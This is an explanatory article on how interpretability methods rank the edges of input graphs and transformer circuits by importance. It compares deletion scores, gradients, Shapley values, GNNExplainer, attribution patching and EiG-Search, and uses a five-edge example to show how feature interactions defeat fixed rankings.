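# Ranking edges by importance when features interact, and explanations that choose combinations instead

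## Edges, importance scores and explanations of limited size

A trained neural network computes its output through millions or billions of numerical steps, and nobody can tell by reading its weights which parts of the input or the network a given output depended on. Explanation methods try to identify these parts. Many of them give each part a number, called its importance score, and list the few parts with the highest scores.

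A list made this way treats each part as if it had its own importance, which is sometimes accurate enough. But two parts may have no effect separately and a large effect together, and two others may do the same job, so that either is unnecessary when the other is present. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in trained networks and how to handle it. Much of the disagreement is about the edges of a graph, and researchers use "edge" in two senses.

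### Edges in the input and edges in the model

A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some of them. In a molecule, the atoms are the nodes and the bonds are the edges. A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as its input. In each layer, every node receives a message, which is a list of numbers, along each of its edges, combines the messages and updates its state. After three layers, a node's state can depend on anything up to three edges away. The output may be a label for one node, such as whether a person likes basketball, or for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations.

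*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) defined an explanation as a small subgraph of the input that keeps the model's prediction likely. On molecules, the method picked out chemically meaningful pieces such as rings and the NO2 group. Most later methods kept the same general form. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found that a few methods output a subgraph directly, while most score every edge and then apply a threshold.

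The other kind of edge lies inside the model. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, consists of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which process each position separately. Each component reads from a shared running sum, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Any component can therefore in principle read what any earlier one wrote, and researchers draw an edge for each such pathway, even if it skips many layers. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) count three edges from an earlier component to an attention head, because a head reads the stream through three separate inputs.

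A circuit is a set of these nodes and edges that reproduces one behaviour. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 Small, an early language model, uses to complete sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Their algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 edges.

Input edges differ from one molecule to the next, whereas component edges stay the same for every prompt once a researcher has decided how finely to divide the model. Still, selecting edges is similar enough in the two settings that methods built for one can be used in the other. Tan and colleagues used PGExplainer, a method built for GNNs, to score component edges in 16 small transformers whose true circuits they knew by construction. Its median score for separating circuit edges from the rest was 0.950,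 where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

### Taking an edge away

To test whether an edge matters, one removes it and observes how the output changes. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) showed that removal is ambiguous even for input edges. Suppose a node averages the messages from three neighbours, so that each message has weight 1/3. If two of the edges are deleted from the graph, the model recomputes the average and the remaining message gets weight 1. If the same two messages are silenced but the edges stay in place, the remaining message keeps its weight of 1/3.

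The two kinds of removal agree exactly in a GIN, a GNN that simply sums its messages. They can differ in a GCN, which scales messages by the number of neighbours, and in a GATv2, which weights them by attention. Di Mauro and colleagues built edge rankings with each kind of removal and tested every ranking under both. In nine of the 11 GCN and GATv2 cases they could evaluate, each ranking did better under the kind of removal used to build it. A smaller problem is that GNN software stores a bond as two directed arcs, so removing one arc leaves the message in the other direction intact. Another is that deleting bonds can leave a chemically invalid structure.

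The usual operation on an edge inside a transformer is patching, which means running the model on a prompt while overwriting the value the edge carries. The replacement can be zero, an average over many prompts, or the value from a second, "corrupted" prompt in which the behaviour should not occur. Conmy and colleagues preferred the corrupted prompt, which was also the most common choice in earlier work. The argument for it is that zeros and averages can push a model into states it would never reach on its own. The choice of corrupted prompt also matters. In the much-studied indirect-object task, the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and the correct continuation is "Mary". Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that if the corrupted prompt replaces Mary with a random name, the task becomes telling the right name from a random one, which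 is different from producing the right name.

### The value function

All of these procedures can be described in the same notation. Let N be the set of all edges (or features), and let S be any subset of N. The value function v(S) is the model's output score when only the edges in S are kept and the rest are removed or replaced. The score might be the number the model assigns to its predicted class or, in a language model, the number it assigns to the correct next word minus the number it assigns to a competing word. The intact model's score is v(N), and v(∅) is the score when every edge is removed or replaced.

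The notation comes from cooperative game theory, where v(S) is what a coalition S of players can earn. It doesn't specify how to remove the features outside S, so we must also state the removal rule. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists three standard rules for ordinary input features: replace the absent features with a fixed reference value, draw replacements at random from a reference set, or draw them from their conditional distribution given the features still present. The last two rules agree only if the features are statistically independent.

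Measuring v(S) for one set on one input takes a single run of the model, or more if the replacements are random. But as the number of edges grows, there are soon too many sets to measure them all. Five edges have 32 subsets, and 50 edges have about 10^15.

Circuit researchers usually report a rescaled version of v(S). Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit S as (v(S) − v(∅)) / (v(N) − v(∅)), which is 0 if the circuit scores the same as the empty circuit and 1 if it scores the same as the intact model.

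### Additivity and interaction

A value function is additive if every edge i has a fixed worth wᵢ such that, for every set S,

v(S) = v(∅) + the sum of wᵢ over the edges i in S.

Here wᵢ is v({i}) − v(∅), the gain from keeping edge i alone, so with 50 edges, 51 measurements would determine all 10^15 values. The direction of the test also doesn't matter, since adding edge i to an empty graph gains exactly what removing it from the full graph loses.

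The simplest departure from additivity involves two edges. Edge i adds v({i, j}) − v({j}) when j is present and v({i}) − v(∅) when j is absent. The pairwise interaction is the difference between these two gains:

I(i, j) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅).

If v is additive, I(i, j) is zero. A positive value means synergy, where the pair contributes more than the sum of its members' separate contributions. In the extreme case, neither has any effect without the other (a logical AND). A negative value means redundancy, where the pair contributes less than that sum. In the extreme case, either member alone has the full effect (a logical OR). Words can interact in the same way as edges. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) gives the example of "not" and "good" in a film review, whose joint effect on the judged sentiment differs from the sum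 of their separate effects.

The same four-term pattern works for one edge against all the others together. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) defines a feature's interaction effect as its effect in context minus its effect alone. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) arrived at this quantity from causal statistics in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They compared patching a corrupted value into a normal run ("noising") with patching a normal value into a corrupted run ("denoising"), and proved that for a single component the two results differ by exactly the interaction between that component and everything that bypasses it.

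Pairwise interactions measured from the empty set can miss interactions among three or more edges. If three edges produce a score of 1 only when all three are present, every pair has an interaction of zero, yet v is not additive. Tan and colleagues instead start from the intact model, patch out two edges, and subtract the two separate effects from the joint effect. This method detects the three-edge interaction, but the two methods can disagree in general. A complete account needs a term for every subset of two or more components. Vaidvanathan and colleagues proved that the effect of patching a set of components is the sum of the single effects plus one such term per subset. The 26 attention heads in the published indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 Small have 325 pairs and about 67 million subsets in all.

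Tan and colleagues worked out where the interaction comes from when two edges enter the same component. If patching changes the two edges' messages by small amounts d₁ and d₂, the interaction is approximately d₁ᵀQd₂, where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score with respect to that component's input. Q measures curvature, so if the score changed linearly with that input, Q would be zero and the two effects would add. Attention and MLP blocks are nonlinear, so Q need not be zero, and how much curvature a trained model has over the range that patching covers has to be measured.

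### Interaction is not correlation

Interaction is a property of the model, given a removal rule, while correlation is a property of the data. They are easy to confuse because both can make one feature's score depend on another feature.

*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) uses house prices to distinguish interaction between features from dependence in the data. Longitude and latitude predict little by themselves but a lot in combination with the other features, an interaction that arises because together they fix the location. Closeness to the ocean is an example of dependence, since it predicts price well alone but isn't needed once the location is known.

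The effects of interaction and dependence can even cancel. König and colleagues take a target Y = X₁ + X₂ + cX₁X₂ with normally distributed features, and let v measure the share of the variation in Y that a set of features explains. Each feature explains half the variation and the pair explains all of it when c = 0 and the features are uncorrelated, but also when c = √6 and their correlation is 0.5. The value functions are identical, though the second case has a strong interaction and a strong dependence.

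That v describes a whole dataset, but the removal rule can also make the explanation of a single prediction depend on correlations in the data. Suppose a model outputs x₁ + x₂, the two features are always equal and average zero in the data, and the input is (1, 1). If absent features revert to zero, the four values are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the interaction is 0, as it should be for a sum. If the absent feature is instead filled in with its likeliest value given the other, either feature alone yields 2 and the interaction is −2, so the features look redundant even though the model is additive. Deleting edges or patching in values from a fixed second prompt avoids this problem, although correlations in the training data may still have shaped what the model learned.

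### The size-limited problem

An explanation that keeps every edge explains nothing, so one sets a size limit k and asks for the best set within it:

choose S to make v(S) as large as possible, subject to S having at most k edges.

Ying and colleagues posed the GNN version with a limit on the size of the subgraph, and noted that there are exponentially many candidates. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, also require the subgraph to be connected, arguing that people find disconnected pieces hard to understand.

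The difficulty of the problem depends heavily on scale. A molecule with 30 bonds has 593,775 possible sets of six bonds, and a computer can try them all. A graph with 32,000 edges has about 10^210 possible sets of 68 edges, which is too many to try.

Making a circuit's score as large as possible is only one possible goal. Some edges lower the score, so a circuit without them can outscore the intact model. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two measures, one for how high the circuit scores and one for how close its score is to the intact model's. They average each measure over circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges so that the comparison doesn't depend on a single size.

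### A five-edge example

A graph small enough to check by hand makes the later arguments easier to follow. It has five edges (a, b, c, d and g), and its value function adds 4 if a and b are both kept, 3 if at least one of c and d is kept, and 2 if g is kept.

| Edges kept | v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| a alone, or b alone | 0 |
| a and b | 4 |
| c alone, or d alone | 3 |
| c and d | 3 |
| g alone | 2 |
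| all five | 9 |

In a molecule, edges a and b could be two bonds of one functional group, which the model detects only when the group is whole. Edges c and d could be two copies of the same evidence, such as the same side group at two places, where one copy is enough. Bond g contributes independently of the rest. In a circuit, a and b would be two pathways that a later component needs at once, and d would be a backup for c.

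From the table, I(a, b) = 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4, which is synergy, and I(c, d) = 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3, which is redundancy. All other pairs have zero interaction. With a limit of k = 3, there are ten sets of three edges to compare, and the best keep a, b and either c or d, for a score of 7.

### Four views and two disagreements

One approach is to score each edge once and keep the top k. The score may come from occlusion, which removes one edge and records the change in output, or from the gradient of the output with respect to the edge's weight. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) describes both. Shapley values, which average an edge's contribution over all the sets it could join, and edge attribution patching, which estimates patching effects from gradients, also give one number per edge. Ying and colleagues, who developed GNNExplainer, wrote that some edges matter only together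 and that no simple linear combination captures their joint contribution. Their method still ends by thresholding a mask with one number per edge, although it learns those numbers jointly.

A second group of researchers would first model the interactions explicitly, using either indices that score pairs and larger groups or a fitted surrogate function, and then choose the set. A third group would search for the set directly. Yuan and colleagues do this, arguing that one cannot convert the importance of nodes or edges into the importance of a subgraph. The most demanding researchers want proof that the set preserves the prediction however the other features vary within a stated range, and that no smaller set does.

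These views differ on two questions. The first is how far trained models depart from additivity, and recent evidence is mixed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested one well-known connection in GPT-2 Small and found that changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the head rankings that noising and denoising produce on the same kind of task in GPT-2 Medium. The second question is whether methods that need more computation give better explanations. Even where interactions are large, a quick ranking may happen to pick a good set, and a longer search may find one that scores well only because of the removal rule.

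## The case for scoring each edge once

If v is additive, each edge i adds a fixed worth wᵢ to any set it joins, so scoring the edges once and sorting them gives the best set at every size. To prove this, let T be the k edges with the largest worths, and let S be any other set of k edges. S contains at least one edge that isn't in T and lacks at least one that is. Replacing the first with the second can't lower the score, because every edge in T is worth at least as much as any edge outside it. Repeating this turns S into T, so v(T) ≥ v(S). T should omit any edges with negative worth, since an explanation may have fewer than k edges.

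With 50 edges and a limit of ten, there are about ten billion sets of ten to compare, but the 51 measurements that determine an additive v are enough to find the best set. The same ranking also gives the best set for every other limit.

Sorting edges by score also finds the best set under one common kind of interaction. A two-class classifier usually computes a number called a logit and converts it into a probability along an S-shaped curve. Even when the edges' effects on the logit add up, their effects on the probability don't, because a second piece of evidence adds little once the first has pushed the probability close to 1. This makes the edges look redundant. But the curve always rises, so the set of k edges with the highest logit also has the highest probability. An interaction measured in probabilities therefore isn't enough to show that a ranking is wrong.

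### Deletion and gradients

The most direct score for an edge is its deletion score, v(N) − v(N∖{i}), which equals wᵢ if v is additive. Scoring every edge takes one run of the model per edge, plus one for the intact graph. This takes little compute for a molecule with 30 bonds but a lot for the component edges of GPT-2 Small, where the runs have to be repeated for every prompt.

Gradients take less computation than deletion. Each edge is given a weight ω that multiplies its message, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The derivative of the output with respect to ω, taken at 1, is the rate at which the output changes as the edge starts to fade. One backward pass, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, gives this number for all edges at once. However, the gradient measures only the slope at ω = 1, while deletion measures the whole change in output as ω goes from 1 to 0. The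 two are sure to agree only if the output is linear in ω.

*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* shows when this happens in a GNN. Even without nonlinear steps, the output can curve as an edge's weight changes, because the same input edge carries a message in every layer. A signal that crosses the edge in two layers is multiplied by its weight ω twice, which gives a term in ω². The curve disappears if each layer's copy of the edge has its own weight. In a linear GNN that sums its messages, the gradient for each copy then equals the effect of deleting it, and removing any number of edges from a single layer changes the output by exactly the sum of their gradients.

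Trained GNNs have nonlinear steps, usually ReLU units, which keep positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. The theory extends to them on average if every unit is active independently and with the same probability, but that is a strong assumption for a trained network. The experiments are better evidence. In a four-layer GNN trained to predict a node's distance from the nearest infected node, layer-by-layer gradients and deletions gave very similar scores in all four layers.

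A gradient can still miss an important edge if the output is flat near ω = 1 and drops only as ω falls further, a problem called saturation. Integrated gradients, the standard fix, averages the slope along a path from a baseline to the actual input. Di Mauro and colleagues applied it to the edges of GNNs by fading the edges in from 0 to 1, so the scores add up to the difference between the output of the intact graph and the output with every edge faded out.

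### GNNExplainer and PGExplainer

GNNExplainer starts from the problem of choosing a subgraph that keeps the prediction likely. To avoid trying every subgraph, Ying and colleagues replaced the choice of one with a probability distribution over all of them, in which each edge i is present with its own probability pᵢ, independently of the others:

P(S) = the product of pᵢ over the edges in S, times the product of (1 − pᵢ) over the edges outside S.

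This is called a mean-field approximation. The method then makes a second approximation by running the model on one average graph, in which edge i has weight pᵢ, instead of averaging over many random subgraphs. This step would be mathematically justified if the objective were convex, but for neural networks it isn't. Ying and colleagues defended it because it often led to good explanations in their experiments. Gradient descent adjusts the pᵢ, with one penalty on the total size of the mask and another that pushes each pᵢ towards 0 or 1. Finally, the method removes edges whose pᵢ is below a threshold.

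The independence assumption applies to the distribution and doesn't require v to be additive. During training, the gradient for one edge depends on the current weights of the others, so the final weights can reflect interactions. But independent probabilities can't represent a choice of exactly one of two edges when either would do. If both probabilities are 0.5, there is a one-in-four chance of keeping both edges and the same chance of keeping neither.

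According to *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, joint training often adds rather little. The best mask value for an edge is 1 if its gradient is positive at every weight from 0 to 1, and 0 if the gradient is negative throughout. So one could skip the training and keep the edges with positive gradients. In a one-layer linear GNN that classifies nodes by whether they have more red or blue neighbours, this rule reproduced GNNExplainer's masks almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 means identical up to scale). In the four-layer infection model, the similarity was 0.85.

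The sign condition held for most edges when GNNs trained on real data labelled nodes. When they labelled whole graphs, almost all gradients changed sign somewhere between 0 and 1, so the proof doesn't cover the molecule examples. The proof also considers one edge at a time, so it doesn't show that joint training never picks up an interaction. Still, the result helps the case for simple scores. A mask that follows only the sign of the gradient also loses information, because it gives zero both to edges that count against the prediction and to irrelevant edges.

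GNNExplainer trains a new mask for every prediction. PGExplainer, which Luo and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains one network on a whole dataset to produce the masks, as *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) describes. In *EiG-Search*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) timed both on Mutagenicity, a dataset of 4,337 molecules. PGExplainer needed 977 seconds of training and then 0.03 seconds per molecule, while GNNExplainer took 1.44 seconds per molecule without prior training. At those rates, PGExplainer takes less total time for more than about 700 molecules. The quality of its explanations was very high on one set of molecules, NCI1, but the lowest of all the methods on another, MUTAG.

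### Edge attribution patching

For edges inside a transformer, the equivalent of deletion is to patch one edge at a time. Edge attribution patching estimates all of these effects together. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score an edge by

(value on the corrupted prompt − value on the normal prompt) × gradient of the output score with respect to that value.

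Suppose an edge carries the value 2 on the normal prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the output score rises by 3 for each unit of that value. The estimated effect of patching is (0.5 − 2) × 3 = −4.5. In a real model the value is a long list of numbers, and the multiplication is a dot product. One forward pass on each prompt supplies the values, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every edge. Scoring every edge in GPT-2 Small therefore takes three passes per pair of prompts instead of more than 32,000. The method averages each edge's estimated effect over many pairs, sorts the edges by the absolute value of that average and keeps the top k. It uses absolute values because edges that lower the output score are also part of how the model works.

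Syed and colleagues tested attribution patching on three tasks for which earlier researchers had identified a circuit. They checked how well each method separated the edges in that circuit from the rest. Attribution patching did better than ACDC, a slower method that actually patches edges, on two of the three tasks and on average. Syed and colleagues point out that the reference circuits are imperfect, so the results show agreement with earlier work more than they prove correctness.

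The ranking did surprisingly well given how poor the individual estimates were. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects and were about twice as large as they should have been. These errors came from curvature in the output, which changed quickly at first and then levelled off as the researchers moved an edge's value gradually from normal to corrupted. A ranking can still be useful despite this kind of error, as long as the important edges stay near the top.

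*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) measured the faithfulness of circuits in GPT-2 Small on a scale where 0 is the model with every edge patched and 1 is the intact model. On subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet ... are"), circuits found by attribution patching scored close to 0 until they had 1,000 edges. The method had underrated the essential edge from the input to the first MLP block. It had also chosen many attention heads with no incoming edges. The researchers prune such heads because they do nothing, and at 100 and 200 edges this removed the entire circuit.

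They used the same remedy as for input edges. EAP-IG averages the gradient over five points between the corrupted input and the normal one, so it takes roughly five times as much computation as plain attribution patching. Its circuits did as well or better on all six tasks. Its scores also followed true patching effects more closely, with correlations above 0.8 on every task. Oddly, the ranking was no more accurate overall. It improved only among roughly the top 50 edges, which seems to have been enough to explain the circuits' performance.

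Hanna and colleagues also ranked the edges by their true patching effects. On the indirect-object task, circuits built from these scores quickly passed 0.8, while both gradient methods stalled at about 0.6 when they used the same output measure. So part of the apparent failure of ranking comes from errors in the gradient estimates, and a better single score would fix it. However, even with the true effects, the researchers used a greedy procedure to assemble circuits instead of taking the top k edges, because it gave more faithful circuits.

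Sorting edges by score is still standard practice. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) keeps the top k edges by absolute EAP-IG score and defines circuit size as the first k that recovers a target share of performance. *MINAR* (2026) applies both scores to the internal computation graphs of GNNs. *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (2025) describes ranking input edges by weight and keeping the highest as the conventional method, but proposes a greedy alternative that builds connected subgraphs.

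### Shapley values and LIME

All of the scores so far start from the intact model or from one path through it. The Shapley value takes every context into account. For n edges, the score of edge i is

φᵢ = the sum, over all sets S that do not contain i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The second bracket is the gain from adding edge i to S. The first is a weight. If we add the edges to an empty graph in random order, the weight is the probability that the edges already there when we add i are exactly those in S. So φᵢ is the average gain from adding i, over all orders.

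In the five-edge example, edge a adds 4 if b is already there and nothing otherwise. Since b comes first in half the orders, a scores 2, and so does b. Edge c adds 3 if it comes before d and nothing if it comes after, so c and d score 1.5 each. Edge g always adds 2, so it scores 2. The five scores sum to 9, which is v(N) − v(∅).

Sarpong and Commey class this as an additive attribution method, but using Shapley values doesn't require believing that the model is additive. The scores add up to the total for any v, including one full of interactions. The claim is only that if people want one number per edge, the interactions have to be divided among the edges, and averaging over contexts is a fair way to do that. A pair's interaction, for instance, is split equally between its two members.

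The Shapley value is called fair because Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this formula meets four conditions: the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅), two edges that contribute identically score the same, an edge that never changes v scores zero, and adding two value functions adds their scores. This is a strong argument for using the Shapley value to divide credit. But none of the conditions is about finding the best k edges, so when v isn't additive, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the k highest-scoring edges are the best set of k. Calculating the scores exactly also requires v for all 2ⁿ sets, so in practice people estimate them from a sample of orders.

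LIME computes one number per feature in a different way. It masks the input at random many times, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to masked inputs that resemble the original. The coefficients are the scores. The linear model assumes that the features' effects add up, an approximation that should hold near the original input. The user decides what counts as "near", and that choice can change the scores.

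In the example, edges a and b are worth 4 together and nothing apart. A linear fit to all four combinations of these two edges, weighted equally, gives each edge a coefficient of 2, the same as its Shapley value. If the fit uses only the intact pair and the two versions with one edge missing, each coefficient is 4, the same as the edge's deletion score. With the right weights, a linear fit returns exact Shapley values, which is how KernelSHAP, a widely used method, computes them.

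In an additive model, deletion, Shapley values and LIME would all return wᵢ, provided that they removed features in the same way. In practice they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Both interactions and different removal rules can cause such disagreement, so the figure doesn't measure how additive the models were. But anyone who defends an importance ranking still has to specify which ranking they mean.

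### EiG-Search

The best direct evidence for sorting edges comes from Lu and colleagues, who compared it with methods that search for subgraphs. In the first of its two steps, EiG-Search scores every input edge with a "linear gradient", the change in output between the graph with and without the edge, divided by the change in the edge's weight. For an ordinary unweighted edge, the weight goes from 1 to 0, so the division doesn't change the score. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* proved that the score is simply the effect of deleting the edge.

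The second step sorts the edges and tries every cut-off from the top two edges to all but one. For each candidate set S it measures how far the predicted probability falls when S is removed, and subtracts how far it falls when only S is kept. The intact score cancels out, which leaves

v(S) − v(N∖S).

The method picks the cut-off with the highest value. A molecule with 30 bonds needs fewer than 100 runs of the model in all, although its bonds have about a billion subsets.

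Choosing the cut-off separately for each graph is an advantage because the number of important edges varies between graphs. Suppose a GNN detects NO2 groups. Nitrobenzene has one and p-dinitrobenzene has two, so an explanation of fixed size is wrong for at least one of them. A method that must return a connected subgraph also can't select both groups in p-dinitrobenzene without including part of the ring between them, whereas a sorted list of edges has no such restriction.

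EiG-Search took 0.14 seconds per molecule on Mutagenicity. SubgraphX, Yuan and colleagues' search over connected subgraphs, took 420 seconds on average, about 3,000 times as long. Lu and colleagues also reported that EiG-Search achieved higher values of v(S) − v(N∖S) than nine other methods, including SubgraphX, in all six combinations of dataset and GNN they tried. On three synthetic tasks with known answers, EiG-Search was the most accurate on two and second on the third, where it scored 0.947 out of 1 and RCExplainer, which needs training, scored 0.995.

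Some of the gap between EiG-Search and SubgraphX may come from their different targets. EiG-Search picked its cut-offs with the same measure that Lu and colleagues used to judge the results, whereas SubgraphX searched for subgraphs with high Shapley values. In a fairer test, which didn't include SubgraphX, five less computationally demanding methods, including GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and integrated gradients, used the same cut-off search as EiG-Search. All five improved, but EiG-Search still beat them, which suggests that deletion is a good score in its own right.

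Later comparisons are scarce. In *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested EiG-Search and five other existing methods against their own SeeExplainer on ten datasets with two kinds of GNN. SeeExplainer groups neighbouring edges into clusters, then scores each cluster by deleting it whole. On the same measure, it came first in all 20 tests and EiG-Search came second in 15. The margin ranged from about one percentage point to more than 50.

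These results are probably weaker evidence against scoring edges one at a time than they appear, because the explanations seem to have differed in size. Chen and colleagues averaged over five size limits, and SeeExplainer's score was practically identical at all five, as expected if it returned the same set each time. EiG-Search had to keep to each limit. The tests therefore can't separate the benefit of grouping edges from the benefit of choosing the explanation's size. EiG-Search did well against the other single-score methods. On Mutagenicity with a GIN, it scored 56, compared with 8 for PGExplainer and 6 for GNNExplainer.

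### What a ranking needs

The argument doesn't require v to be exactly additive. If some additive function stays within ε of v for every set of at most k edges, the top k edges by that function's worths score within 2ε of the best possible set. This is because v is at most ε below the additive function on the chosen set and at most ε above it on the best one. If each worth is off by up to δ, the loss can grow by another 2kδ.

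The bound is reassuring when interactions are small, but it depends on the largest gap for any set of that size. A model could be additive for nearly every pair of edges and still have one strong interaction that spoils the list. The scores also may not carry over to small circuits, because deletion and attribution patching measure small changes to the intact model, while a circuit of 68 edges out of 32,000 is almost the empty model. For the scores to carry over, v has to be close to additive all the way from the intact model to the empty one.

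In a more cautious version of the view, scores are used only to make a shortlist, and a slower method is used for the final choice. Syed and colleagues recommended this themselves. Running ACDC on the edges that attribution patching had kept identified the documentation circuit better than attribution patching alone. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also makes a shortlist, selecting the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and then ranking the edges between them. Ranking with its best-performing score recovers over 80% of the model's performance using about 10% of the candidate edges.

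Even a modest shortlist saves a lot of work. Cutting 40 input edges to 15 reduces the number of possible six-edge sets from 3.8 million to 5,005, few enough to try them all. The order within the shortlist and the exact scores no longer matter. But the search can find a good set only if all its edges are on the shortlist, and an edge that scores near zero by itself is dropped before the search begins, however much it matters in combination.

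## How a fixed ranking fails when edges act together

In the five-edge example, keeping both a and b adds 4, keeping at least one of c and d adds 3, and keeping g adds 2. The table lists each edge's gain when added to the empty graph, its deletion score and its Shapley value.

| Edge | Added alone | Deleted alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| c | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
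| d | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| g | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The scores agree only on g, the one edge that doesn't interact with any other. Adding each edge on its own ranks c and d highest and a and b lowest, and deleting each edge on its own does the opposite. The next table gives v for the top k edges of each ranking. Where the choice between tied edges changes v, it gives both values.

| Size limit k | Added alone | Deleted alone | Shapley value | Best possible |
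|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 or 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 or 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Ranking by lone gains keeps both c and d at k = 2, although the second copy adds nothing, and at k = 4 it includes only one of a and b, which is useless without the other. Ranking by deletion picks one of a and b first, which is useless at k = 1. It includes neither c nor d until k = 4, because removing either one has no effect while the other is present. The Shapley ranking averages each edge's effect over all combinations of the other edges, and it still misses the best set at every size below 4.

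Ranking by lone gain always gives the best single edge, because lone gain measures what each edge does by itself. Ranking by deletion score always gives the best set of n − 1 edges, because it drops the edge whose removal lowers v least. For sizes in between, both rankings depend on an edge's effect staying the same when the other edges in the set change. This would be guaranteed if v were additive, but here it isn't.

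### The best sets need not be nested

A better score can't fix this at every size. The best pairs, {c, g} and {d, g}, score 5 and both contain g. The best triples, {a, b, c} and {a, b, d}, score 7 and both leave g out. But the top three edges of any ranking include its top two, so a ranking that starts with a best pair still includes g at k = 3 and can reach only 5 there, while one that starts with a best triple can reach only 4 at k = 2.

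This argument applies however the edges are scored, whether by gradients, learned masks or Shapley values. It also applies to greedy search that only adds edges, since its sets are nested too. In this example, every ranking falls at least 2 short of the best score at some set size.

For any single k, a ranking can select the best set by scoring its edges 1 and all others 0, but one has to find that set first. Non-nested best sets are therefore mainly a problem for people who compute one ranking and cut it at many sizes, as circuit researchers often do when they plot faithfulness against circuit size.

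Statisticians have known for decades that good individual features needn't make good sets. In 1974 Cover gave an example of two experiments where the first is better if you can run only one, but two independent runs of the second are better than any other pair of runs. Peña and Nilsson proved a much more general result in *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*. They judge a set of features by the error rate of the best possible classifier that uses only those features. Adding features can't increase this error. For any ordering of the subsets consistent with that constraint, there is a probability distribution that produces it.

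A method that leaves even one set of size k unexamined can't guarantee finding the best set of that size, because the unexamined set might be the best by an arbitrarily large margin. This is a worst-case result about data distributions. It rules out a general guarantee for rankings, but we can't infer from it how often trained networks behave this badly.

### Synergy, redundancy, reversal and parity

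Adding edges one at a time misses synergy. Adding edge a or edge b alone gains nothing, so both come last in that ranking, although together they are worth more than anything else in the graph. Chen and colleagues give the nitro group of a molecule as an example for input edges. The whole group contributes more than the sum of its bonds' separate contributions.

Deletion detects synergy, but it counts the joint effect once for every edge involved. If ten edges contributed 4 only when all ten were present, each would have a deletion score of 4. If an explanation could include only nine edges, a ranking by deletion might select nine of these ten and gain nothing.

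Component edges can behave this way simply because one comes after the other. Tan and colleagues point out that patching a downstream edge may overwrite the effect of a patch further upstream. If a signal has to cross both edges, patching either one stops it, and patching the other as well has no further effect.

Deleting edges one at a time misses redundancy. Edges c and d each have a deletion score of zero, so removing every edge with a zero score would remove both and lose 3. Attention heads in GPT-2 that act as backups for other heads cause the same problem in circuits.

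Removing all the individually dispensable features is safe under some conditions. Peña and Nilsson proved that it leaves exactly the smallest set with the lowest possible error if every combination of feature values can occur and no two classes ever tie as the most likely. This works because the error is averaged over a whole population. Suppose the label is 1 when either of two independent features is 1. Either feature is enough for a person who has both, but other people have only one, so discarding either feature generally lowers accuracy across the population. An explanation of a single prediction covers only one case, where both features may be present, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

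An edge or feature can also raise the score in one context and lower it in another. Oh uses the function 2x₁ − 3x₁x₂ to test for this kind of sign reversal. For the input (1, 1), with absent features set to zero, the score is 0 with neither feature, 2 with x₁ alone, 0 with x₂ alone and −1 with both. So x₁ adds 2 alone and subtracts 1 when x₂ is present, and its Shapley value is the average, +0.5. The highest-scoring set is x₁ alone, but both deletion scores are negative, so a rule that drops features with negative scores would return an empty set.

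Parity is the hardest case for scores that measure how much each feature adds when no others are present. The simplest parity function is XOR (exclusive or), which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose the input is (1, 0) and we replace absent features with fair coin flips. The average output is 1/2 with neither feature, 1/2 with either one alone, and 1 with both, so each feature scores exactly zero. Under the same removal rule, each feature of an AND at the input (1, 1) gets a positive score, because fixing one feature at 1 raises the average output from 1/4 to 1/2.

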